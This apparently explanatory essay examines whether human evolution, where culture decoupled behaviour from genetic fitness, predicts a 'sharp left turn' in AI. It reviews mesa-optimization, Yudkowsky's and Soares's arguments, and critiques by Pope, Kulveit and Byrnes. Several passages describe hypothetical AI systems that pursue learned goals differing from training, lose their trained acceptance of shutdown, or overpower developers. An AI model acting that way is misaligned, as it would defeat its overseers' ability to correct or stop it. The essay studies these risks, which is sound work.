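# Did Human Culture Break the Link Between Behaviour and Genetic Fitness Suddenly, and Does the Case Apply to AI?

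## The argument from human evolution, step by step

The argument from human evolution belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It starts from the puzzle that natural selection shaped human ancestors through reproduction alone, yet many people choose to raise far fewer children than they could.

For much of history women could bear five to seven children, according to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a world figure of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think humanity's fertility has probably now fallen below replacement, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population stable. Wars and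 pandemics never pushed it below that level. They also find that the fall has come mostly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, so small families are no longer limited to the rich.

The fertility transition was the historical fall from large to small families that began in Europe and spread to most of the world. It went along with rising living standards, so scarcity is a poor explanation. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* points out that the decline looks odd from an evolutionary point of view, because biologists expect animals to breed more when resources grow.

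Some AI safety researchers treat this history as a precedent. Evolution selected human minds for genetic fitness, but once those minds were clever enough, they pursued other things. The researchers expect that training an AI could go the same way, and that very little would look wrong until late.

### Selection and training

Offspring inherit traits from their parents with some variation, and the variants that leave more descendants become common over the generations. This process is natural selection, and nobody directs it. It favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an individual's genes spread, relative to rival genes, through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

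*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) explains how to calculate inclusive fitness. An individual is credited with the changes its own actions make to the number of offspring that it and its relatives have. Relatives' offspring are discounted according to how closely the relative is related to the individual, and each child counts only once. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, follows from this. It states that selection favours helping a relative when *c* < *br*, where *c* is the helper's loss in offspring, *b* is the relative's gain and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so selection favours giving up one child only if a brother or sister raises more than two extra. A childless aunt can have high inclusive fitness, but only if her help adds many children to her siblings' families. Such help does little to explain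 populations in which her siblings have small families too.

Wild and West write that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximize fitness. An animal doesn't need to know what a gene is for this to happen, because it has proxy drives such as hunger, sexual desire and fear. Proxy drives are evolved wants that promoted fitness in ancestral conditions, even though the animals did not want fitness itself.

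Training an AI model is a different process with a similar outline. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour. A "loss" measures how bad its outputs are, and gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters in small steps. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness with only a ball, where one lets the ball roll a little, stops it, and repeats. Each step changes each parameter θ to θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss and ε is a small number that sets the step size. The ball finds a nearby low point, which may not be the lowest.

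In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards based on the results of its actions, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a second model that developers have trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

Training is when these adjustments happen. In deployment, people use the model to answer real questions, and its parameters ordinarily stay the same. Between the two, developers test the model on data they held back from training, because it could memorize its training examples and be useless on new ones.

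In both cases, a slow process changes a learner through feedback, called the training signal. For genes, this signal is differences in reproduction, and for a model, it is losses or rewards. The slow process is the outer loop, and the faster learning within what it has shaped is the inner loop. When a child learns to talk, for example, that learning is an inner loop, and it doesn't change her genes.

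*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the field its technical vocabulary for this. Its "base optimizer" is the outer loop. Its "mesa-optimizer" is a specific kind of inner loop, a learned system that itself searches through options for the ones that score best by some objective of its own. That objective may differ from the one used in training, as the paper illustrates with a toy example. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward in all of these mazes, so the reward does not distinguish between the two objectives. If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

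A change like the one from red doors to blue is a distribution shift, meaning that the learner now meets situations different from those that shaped it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a person's decision not to have children may be a case of the same kind. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to live up to intense scrutiny.

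### Yudkowsky and Soares

Three years later, much more depended on the analogy. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, listed dozens of reasons to expect that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Points 15 and 16 are based on human evolution.

In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that training a model hard on an exact loss function does not by itself make that function the model's goal. He thinks there are deep theoretical reasons for this, and that human evolution shows it happening in practice. Selection applied one very exact and simple criterion to human ancestors, but the minds it produced do not pursue that criterion.

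In point 15, Yudkowsky expects abilities to grow fast at some stage, and many of the conditions that good behaviour had depended on to fail at about the same time. In his human example, farming began about 40,000 years into a "50,000 year Cro-Magnon takeoff" (Cro-Magnons were early modern humans in Europe), and humans broke with fitness only later, in a final burst that brought contraception and other technology far beyond anything in the ancestral environment. During that burst, people also reflected on themselves more and culture programmed them more. On this account, know-how had been growing quickly compared with natural selection for 40,000 years before farming began, and behaviour still served reproduction. Whether those dates hold up is a question for historical demography.

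Point 16 could be true without point 15. A mind might have the wrong goals from the beginning and show them early, mildly and often, long before it could do much damage. Developers could cope with that, so point 15 is the more alarming of the two.

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He answers that humans are the only observed case of an outer loop producing general intelligence, so other evidence about machine learning, however plentiful, does not include the phenomenon in question. This is a fair point, but a limited one. A single case can show that something is possible, but it provides very little evidence about how often it happens or which of its many circumstances caused it.

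Nate Soares, also of MIRI, named the predicted event the "sharp left turn" in a companion piece from the same summer, *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). It is the point at which an AI's abilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers intended, does not. In Soares's account of human evolution, apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of genetic fitness, because they were incapable of the reasoning. Their descendants are capable of it, and could now choose every meal and every partner by calculating the effect on their genes. Instead, they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

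Soares sharpened this point a few months later in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) with a thought experiment. A surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does the same evolutionary job more efficiently, by finding you safe places with plenty of food. If a love of art also helps you attract mates, the surgeon will compensate for that loss. A fitness maximizer would accept the operation, but Soares would refuse it. He separates the claim that people regularly trade fitness off against other values, which he hopes is uncontroversial, from the claim that an AI which cared about human good only in the way that humans care about fitness would make a bad future. Condom use is evidence for the first claim, but the second needs further argument.

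Soares argues that ability carries over to new situations, while goals do not, because competence is an attractor, a state that many different starting points lead into. Very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because one simple logical structure underlies them all. A system that begins to learn those lessons is drawn further toward competence. But the goal this competence serves is a free parameter, and no comparable pull draws it toward the goals the developers had in mind.

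Yudkowsky gives a closely related reason in his point 21. A false belief leads to failed predictions, and feedback then corrects it. A goal that agrees with the training signal on every training case, as in the maze with the red doors, never produces an error to correct. The reasoning looks sound for situations that feedback does not reach. But if developers keep giving feedback after the doors turn blue, the agent starts to lose reward when it walks to red objects. Much of the later dispute is about that possibility.

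Yudkowsky and Soares restated the analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The economist Robin Hanson summarizes their case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Overcoming Bias, 2025). He says that knowing a mind was produced by selection or training tells you little about what it will want in other conditions, just as nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Hanada, in notes for third- and fourth-year students, uses contraception and the taste for sweet food as the standard illustration of a learned objective that differs from the training objective.

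### The five links

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares sets the reasoning out as a numbered chain. Put in order, it has five links.

1. **Brains improved gradually.** Over millions of years selection enlarged and reworked the brains of hominins, the branch of apes that includes humans and their extinct relatives, by tiny amounts per generation.
2. **Culture made know-how grow fast.** Humans came to rely on cumulative culture: knowledge and habits that people pass on by learning and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent.
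3. **Behaviour came apart from fitness.** People used their new powers to satisfy their proxy drives in ways that no longer spread their genes. This is decoupling: behaviour ceases to track the quantity that the outer loop selected for.
4. **Selection was too slow to correct it.** Genes change over many generations, and the new behaviour arrived much faster than that.
5. **AI training shares the relevant features.** Developers run an outer loop, a trained model may learn and plan by itself inside it, and so a model could acquire abilities, and turn them to other ends, faster than training can respond.

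The links about brains, know-how, behaviour and selection are historical claims, and fossils, stone tools, birth records and genomes can all provide evidence for or against them. The link to AI is a comparison between two processes, so archaeology can't settle it. Critics have also challenged this link most strongly. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that evolution's left turn happened for reasons specific to evolution, and *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes animal breeding as a closer match for gradient descent.

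The claim that selection was too slow also differs from the neighbouring steps because it compares two speeds, how fast behaviour changed and how fast selection could respond. A change in behaviour that takes two generations is sudden only if selection needs many more than two to undo it. If selection could keep up, the decoupling of behaviour from fitness would be temporary, and the warning for AI would be weaker.

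### Three curves

The argument involves at least three quantities with quite different histories: the capacity of the brain, the stock of cultural know-how, and the match between behaviour and fitness. People who retell the argument often merge them by saying that human abilities rose smoothly and then behaviour suddenly stopped serving fitness.

Brain capacity is the quantity in the argument that should have changed gradually. Skull volume is a crude measure of it, but one that can be taken from fossils. The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 ml, and *Homo sapiens* in the late Paleolithic (the last part of the Old Stone Age) averaged 1,499 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. That is a roughly fourfold increase in about seven million years, or about 0.004 ml per generation if the growth is spread evenly over 25-year generations.

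Brain growth was uneven over time. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* stresses how often it paused. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped measurements into 100,000-year bins and found relative stasis from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, stasis again until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* reports a steep rise in relative brain size when the genus *Homo* appeared, around 2.5 million years ago.

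Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) give the most gradual account of brain growth in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They analysed 285 skull measurements, using 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and kinship. Relative to body size, brains grew over time within species, and the appearance of new species did not predict larger brains. They describe the overall pattern as "gradual but accelerating".

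These researchers disagree about the shape of the curve, but this hardly matters for the argument about AI. Even the shorter of Gingerich's two growth phases lasted half a million years, or some 20,000 generations, and selection could act in every one of them.

In the argument from human evolution, "gradual" describes the growth of brain capacity but not of know-how. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) lists brain volume and four measures of technology as separate traits that researchers can plot against time, and recent history supports separating them. Average brain volume peaked in the late Paleolithic and has shrunk a little since, yet everything from the plough to the Moon landing came later. Soares writes that our species "sharply kinked" the curves, and his examples are all measures of technology: airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, at which humans with machines easily outdo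 every other animal. Yudkowsky's "very fast burst" also refers to technology.

The match between behaviour and fitness is the hardest of the three to plot because it cannot be measured from skulls. Counts of births and surviving children come closest. The argument works only if this curve stays high for most of human existence and then drops abruptly. In populations that have completed the fertility transition, the drop does look abrupt. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* reports that births there fell below replacement within one or two generations. But fertility is only part of fitness. Behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour as an adaptation, have long assumed from low birth rates and widespread childlessness that people in industrial societies do not maximize fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that this assumption is partly why they studied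 such people so little.

Yudkowsky and Soares also differ slightly on timing. Soares expects alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as abilities leap forward. In Yudkowsky's chronology, human know-how grows quickly for tens of thousands of years, and behaviour stops matching genetic fitness only near the end. His version is more unsettling for anyone watching an AI improve, because it predicts a long period of fast progress before anything goes wrong.

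### Why the timing matters

An observer who measured early humans' brain volume and counted their surviving children would have seen, for hundreds of thousands of years, brains growing slowly and people behaving much as selection favoured. The observer could not have predicted contraception from either measurement. If AI development follows the same pattern, steady progress and good behaviour so far are weak evidence about what comes next.

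Soares illustrates the point with an invented company, OpenMind, whose engineers train AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives given in plain English, to let designated characters remove them from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. They also answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer other questions. The engineers conclude that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply, and its training to accept shutdown stops working, although its training in reasoning still generalizes well. Soares expects real systems to improve similarly on measures of alignment and create a false sense of security.

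Yudkowsky adds that some failures cannot occur early. A system cannot overpower its developers until it is capable enough, and its behaviour before then may reveal little about what it would do once it could. He grants that researchers can try to provoke such failures in the laboratory ahead of time, but says they would have to predict which ones to provoke, and their fixes would have to still work in a much more capable system.

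If decoupling is slow and visible, almost all of these conclusions reverse. Developers would see small failures first and could correct them while the systems were still weak, and a record of good behaviour would be strong evidence about later behaviour. The practical advice therefore depends less on whether human behaviour stopped promoting genetic fitness than on how suddenly it stopped and whether anything could have counteracted the change.

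Soares admits that if good behaviour so far proves little, it can hardly count against his theory. He writes that his model has the "inconvenient property" that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He could still change his mind, for example if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his picture, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability with no left turn. He cannot say in advance which thresholds those would be, but hopes to know them when he sees them.

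## How culture turned slow changes in the brain into fast growth in know-how

Human brains grew over hundreds of thousands of years, but know-how can now change completely within a lifetime. If better brains led to the know-how, a slow cause had a fast effect. This is possible because know-how piles up only if people pass on nearly all of it, so a small improvement in how well they learn from each other can make a very large difference to how much they know.

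### A simple model of retention

Let K be a group's stock of know-how, counted for example in techniques that its members can use. Each generation keeps a share r of what its parents knew and invents a further amount a. The next generation's stock is then

K′ = rK + a

The stock stops changing when inventions exactly replace losses, at K = a/(1 − r). For example, a group that invents ten techniques per generation and keeps half of its stock ends up with 20, because it then forgets ten and invents ten each generation.

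| Share retained (r) | Level at which the stock settles | Generations to get halfway there from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10a | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100a | 69 |

The people in the bottom row are no more inventive than those in the top row, but they end up knowing fifty times as much. The same small improvement in retention also increases the final stock far more when retention is already high. Raising r from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 2% to the stock, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it.

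Suppose that natural selection improves retention at an even pace, from 0.5 to 0.99 over 2.5 million years. The first doubling of the stock, from 2a to 4a, takes about 1.3 million years. The last doubling, from 50a to 100a, takes about 50,000 years. An archaeologist who could see only the tools might wrongly conclude that the brain had changed dramatically near the end.

In this version the stock always has a ceiling. The ceiling can disappear if existing know-how helps people to invent, as string and hooks help someone to invent the fishing line. If each unit of know-how leads to g new units per generation, then K′ = (r + g)K + a. If r + g is below 1, the stock still settles, now at a/(1 − r − g). If r + g is exactly 1, the stock grows by a in every generation. If r + g is above 1, the stock grows by a larger amount in each generation than in the one before.

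People living through that change might not notice it, because growth can stay very slow for a long time after a group crosses a sharp threshold. With r + g at 1.01, a large stock grows by about 1% per generation and doubles roughly every 70 generations, or 1,700 years. After 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years, it is more than 20,000 times its original size.

### What published models add

Researchers have built several models similar to this equation. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* (2024) models the culture of early hunters as random innovations minus a fixed share that disappears between generations. In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) simulated a population that invents tools at a constant rate and loses some by chance, and its toolkit settled at a steady size. When they let tools combine with each other and with earlier combinations,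 the toolkit could grow exponentially. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) also found that passing culture on produces exponential growth in their models only if existing culture makes people more creative, an effect represented by g in the equation above.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared the effects of retention and different kinds of creativity. Their simulated group starts with two of ten possible simple skills. At each step it invents another of the ten from scratch, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one, and it tends to lose the less useful skills first. They simulated ten groups for 5,000 steps at each setting of the four probabilities. Complex culture built up only when losses made up at most half of all events, with a large jump as that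 share fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative a group's culture became. Combination explained 30%, modification about 10%, and invention from scratch had no significant effect.

The threshold at one half is not very surprising, since a group that loses skills more often than it gains them will run out of skills. But loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently. Their model also assumes no major change in brain architecture, and slightly better teaching or imitation is enough to move a group over the threshold.

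Enquist and colleagues put more weight on creativity, and suggest that people probably became more inventive first, because natural selection can't favour good copying when there is nothing worth copying. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) reports a related obstacle in simulations. When the simulated animals already learned from each other, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When they began by learning alone, the more plausible starting point, copying had to be almost perfect. This would help explain why cumulative culture is so rare.

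Know-how can also grow or shrink with no change in anybody's brain. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, discusses Tasmania, where people lost a series of valuable technologies over about 8,000 years, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. His explanation relies on population size. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, restates the model. Everybody tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies also vary, by an amount that depends on β, and now and then a learner does better than the person they copied. The average skill z changes in each generation by

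Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people. A larger population has more chances of a lucky improvement. If α is seven times β, the skill survives only in a population of about 620 or more. If the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β, the population has to be about 1,670. A group could therefore cross from decline into growth by merging with its neighbours. Kolodny and colleagues note, though, that researchers still debate how closely toolkits depend on population size.

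Growth may also slow down because, as Mesoudi points out, the more a society knows, the longer each newcomer takes to catch up. Mathematics students in Britain learn ideas in roughly the order they were discovered, and even master's students learn nothing newer than about 1900. The age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. In Mesoudi's models, culture reached an upper limit when more complex knowledge took more effort to learn.

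However, culture can also make learning easier. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that early improvements in copying came partly from genetic changes, such as those behind shared attention and language, while later ones came from culture, including teaching, simplified steps and general principles that make details easier to remember. In the simple model, know-how began to raise r, so retention could then improve as fast as culture changed, without further genetic change.

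All these models show that a smooth cause could have had a sudden effect, but not that it did, because nobody knows the value of r for any early human group. Lewis and Laland say there are no data on how accurately different species, or different ways of learning, pass on information.

### Pope's bottleneck

Quintin Pope tries to quantify the change in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). Pope says that most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but all of that learning is lost when they die, and only their genes carry anything over to the next generation. Humans can also pass on part of what they learn through culture.

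Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters humanity's lasting stock of culture, about 120,000 updates' worth is kept, and culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope regards these assumptions as conservative and thinks that a single brain update probably achieves more than a single generation of selection.

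On this view, individual brains improved smoothly, but for a long time this made little difference to human know-how. Once some of what people learned survived their deaths, know-how grew very fast with the same brains. Pope also argues that AI training has no similar bottleneck left to remove.

The estimate is useful for showing how much learning death used to erase. But it is an estimate of a, the amount each generation adds, and the retention model suggests that r, the share of the stock retained, matters at least as much. A population that added 120,000 units per generation and forgot half of its stock each time would level off at 240,000 units. Pope avoids this problem by assuming that the culture people pass on persists, which amounts to setting r close to 1. How humans achieved that is a large part of what needs explaining. The figure of 100,000 also depends on counting one brain update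 and one generation of selection as equal progress, and nobody knows how the two actually compare.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Pope's history is speculative at best. Animals already had many ways to pass things on outside their genes. Mothers pass microbes to their young and shape conditions in the womb, beavers leave dams behind, and many young animals imitate their parents. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another monkey do the same. Kulveit sees this as a sign that monkeys can learn a lot by imitation. If learning from the previous generation was so valuable, and monkeys were equipped for it, he finds it suspicious that the benefit was still unexploited when humans appeared.

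Research on animal culture supports his claim that these channels exist. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) states its main finding in its title and reviews older cases. The songs of humpback whales change over decades. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in fresh water. Within ten years macaques were dipping the potatoes in the sea between bites, and by the 1980s some were digging pools where others couldn't steal them.

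An obvious reply to Kulveit is that none of this amounts to general knowledge of the world. A macaque that can copy potato washing still can't tell another macaque about a waterhole two valleys away. This is a good reason to think language was important, but it doesn't solve the problem with Pope's account, because language may have been a particular invention that arrived fairly suddenly rather than a gradual expansion of existing ways of learning from others.

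Kulveit suggests that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. People copy practices from one another, and a practice spreads if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other person on average. The same rule determines whether an infection becomes an epidemic. Once some practices passed that point, a second evolutionary process was running across many brains, and it continued when individuals died. It was much faster than genetic evolution, and it led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists.

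He illustrates the difference with a toy story. In a fantasy world, any human ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The string holds about as much information as 16 typed characters, so every ancestor could easily learn it and pass it on, but none of them knows it. Nothing changes for ages, until somebody stumbles on the string and fitness jumps. Measuring how well these people could learn from their parents would not have predicted the jump.

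The story shows that Pope's explanation is one of several possible ones, but not that anything like this happened. Pope's argument requires that we understand why human know-how took off. If we do, and if that mechanism is absent from AI development, he argues, then we can't use human evolution to predict how AI will develop. Kulveit denies that we understand it. He adds that some ten thousand generations of genetic evolution have since adapted humans to a cultural world, which hides much of the evidence. Children today are unusually good at absorbing what adults know, but this could be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but it would be odd to explain this by a reserve of harmlessness in their ancestors.

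### Byrnes's three ingredients

Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also thinks that Pope leaves something out. Byrnes says that progress requires people to come up with ideas and pass them on (generation), keep the good ones and drop the bad ones (selection), and build further ideas on those they kept (open-ended accumulation). He says that Pope explains generation at length, including how much information humans can transmit, but omits the other two.

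His example is a group of mathematicians whom someone locks in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though they received no new information from outside. They can do this because they can tell, often without any external check, which ideas make sense. Without that judgment, a group that exchanged ideas faster would mostly exchange more nonsense. (Byrnes later replaces the analogy with evolution by a fictional story that he thinks fits AI better.)

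The charge seems fair for selection, which barely appears in Pope's arithmetic, but too strong for accumulation, since Pope's whole account depends on each generation building on a lasting stock of know-how. The three ingredients also fit the published models quite well. Lewis and Laland included selection in their simulation by making useless skills more likely to disappear, and the simple model produces runaway growth only because old know-how helps to produce new know-how.

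Still, selection may require less insight than the mathematicians suggest. In laboratory experiments, people take turns at a task such as making paper aeroplanes or baskets, and each learns from those who went before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that results can improve along such a chain even when nobody understands why the better versions work, as long as people copy the successful ones. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) gives an example in which successive generations of learners made a wheel turn faster without understanding the physics any better.

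Knowing when to try an improvement may be harder. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) describes a tournament between learning strategies. Strategies that refined existing behaviour generally struggled where nobody had refined it before, and the best entries identified when refining would help. The paper suggests that few animals can make that judgment, which would be another reason cumulative culture is rare.

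Humans probably differ most from other animals in how open-ended their culture is. Homing pigeons can improve a route over successive generations, and many researchers count this as a simple form of cumulative culture. But a route can't get any better once it is straight. A person who has improved a spear can then combine it with glue, string or a throwing stick, and each of these makes further combinations possible.

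### The stone tool record

Stone tools are the best long record of know-how because they survive. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used them to estimate when hominins began to depend on cumulative culture. They broke down each way of making a tool into procedural units, which are roughly the steps in a recipe. They compared 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, also by Paige and Perreault, lists 33 possible units and records whether each is present.

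To find out how complicated a tool can get without cumulative culture, the researchers then looked at tools that other primates use, tools that inexperienced people make in experiments, and stones that someone has struck at random. These took between one and six steps.

Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives results for three periods. From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, the complexity of hominin tools stayed within the range of the comparisons. From 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago, tools took four to seven steps to make, and the most complex were slightly above that range. Later tools took five to 18 steps. Scientific American mentions a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia that took three steps and a roughly 10,000-year-old blade from Finland that took 19.

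Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins probably relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Other evidence from the same broad period includes hearths, regular use of fire, and hafted tools, which have a stone blade fixed to a handle. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because hafting is extremely hard to learn just by watching.

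The date depends a good deal on the method. In an earlier dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) studied 1,197 collections of tools and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. The best-supported dates for a speed-up fell within the past million years, but he warned that they were uncertain, because archaeologists can misjudge the ages of sites and have many more recent sites than old ones. A count of steps also misses what people knew about plants, animals, wood and hides. So 600,000 years ago is better read as the latest likely date for the start of reliance on cumulative culture than as the moment it began.

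The older tools are also hard to interpret because hominins may have reinvented the techniques rather than learned them from each other. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) estimates that the Oldowan, the early tradition of simple stone flakes, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. This looks like the retention model below its threshold, where a small stock of know-how lasts for a very long time without growing. But *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) argues that individuals can reinvent the basic techniques by themselves. If so, the record would be continuous even without teaching.

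### Was there a human revolution?

An older theory makes the break much later and much sharper. *Cultural evolution and population density* (2009) quotes Jared Diamond's claim that human history "took off" around 50,000 years ago in a Great Leap Forward, and notes that others have credited a change in the brain. Yudkowsky's "50,000 year Cro-Magnon takeoff" has much the same date. The archaeological record certainly changed. Lewis and Laland describe more elaborate and standardized toolkits between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago, with needles, drills, tools of antler and ivory, art, and materials that people had carried long distances.

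But several of these things are older. Lewis and Laland also list abstract art, blades, barbed bone points and shell ornaments from African sites between about 90,000 and 65,000 years ago. *Cultural evolution and population density* describes a study in the journal *Science* which argued that people were effectively modern by 200,000 to 160,000 years ago, and that the later bursts came from denser populations. One of these bursts happened in Australia only about 25,000 years ago. A single change in the brain around 50,000 years ago would not easily explain such different dates in different places. Henrich's model could explain them, because it allows one population to cross the threshold long before another with the same brains.

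Neanderthal technology also poses a problem for the brain theory. Paige found no qualitative difference between it and the technology of modern humans in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. He infers that the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans may already have had a modern capacity for cumulative culture. If so, the capacity existed for hundreds of thousands of years before the supposed revolution.

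A late genetic change is still possible. Skulls show how big a brain was but very little about its wiring, and a small change in wiring might have mattered a lot. However, a burst of new tools is poor evidence for such a change, because bursts occur in Kolodny and colleagues' simulations even though the population's abilities never change. According to Live Science's *'Sim' Culture*, bursts happen when big leaps are rare but people quickly work out related tools and combinations after each one. Growth is smooth when big leaps are common.

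### How slow and how fast

The archaeological record fits a gradual improvement in brains fairly well. Gingerich's skull measurements show brain growth resuming about 700,000 years ago after a long pause, not long before stone tools became much more complex. Better brains may have allowed more culture, but Paige and Perreault note that dependence on culture may also have shaped the evolution of brain size. If so, the slow improvement in brains was partly a result of culture as well as a cause of it.

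Know-how also grew slowly at first. The number of steps needed to make the most complex stone tools rose from seven to 18 over about 600,000 years, or 24,000 generations of 25 years. At a steady rate, that is growth of about 0.004% per generation. Arizona State University calls the increase rapid, and it was, compared with the previous 2.7 million years. But nobody alive at the time could have noticed it, and natural selection had thousands of generations to respond.

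Modern growth is far faster. Mesoudi cites a classic finding that the number of papers in a scientific field generally doubles every 10 to 15 years, so it at least triples in a generation. Papers and toolmaking steps are different things to count, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but no reasonable conversion would close the gap.

Culture did eventually make know-how grow fast, but humans had probably depended on cumulative culture for at least 600,000 years, and perhaps for 2 million, before know-how began to change substantially within a few generations. The clearest examples come from the last few centuries. Yudkowsky's date of 50,000 years ago is reasonable for the appearance of a richer and more varied toolkit in some parts of the world, but it is a poor date for when culture began to change faster than genes could adapt. For most of the history of cumulative culture, selection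 would have had a very long time to adapt people to a new technique after it became common.

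## How evolved drives and learned values can stop serving reproduction

More know-how should normally help people raise children. Warm clothing and better hunting tools keep families alive, so the growth of culture doesn't by itself explain why behaviour stopped serving genetic fitness. The phrase "value decoupling" covers two different explanations. People may have kept their old wants but gained new options, such as contraception, or they may have learned new wants from each other, such as the wish for a small family. Either could reduce births, but they can work at very different speeds, and only the second involves a change in values.

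### Old drives and new options

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes how an evolved drive can stop serving its original function when new options appear. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable food. The same taste now leads them to ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find. Human taste buds haven't changed, because overeating is too recent a problem for natural selection to have done much about it.

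The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as they might if taste adjusted to serve fitness.

Yudkowsky's title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. An adaptation is a trait that selection built because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and an organism goes on using its adaptations whether or not they still help. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that selection built every present adaptation in response to past conditions alone, so behaviour promotes fitness today only if today's conditions resemble past ones in the particular ways that the adaptation depends on.

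Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against biologists who treated people and animals as if they were trying to maximize fitness in their current surroundings. They think these biologists confused the apparent goal of natural selection with the animal's own goals. Nothing in the theory requires the two to match, but they are easy to mix up because natural selection works by feedback, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, and some parts of animal minds really do pursue goals.

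Tooby and Cosmides argue that even when humans think about new situations, their planning relies on old categories. On their account, emotions sort each new event into a type that kept recurring in ancestral life, and then prepare the mind to deal with that type. A person can make excellent plans for a situation that no ancestor ever met, but the plans still serve old wants.

### A worked example with contraception

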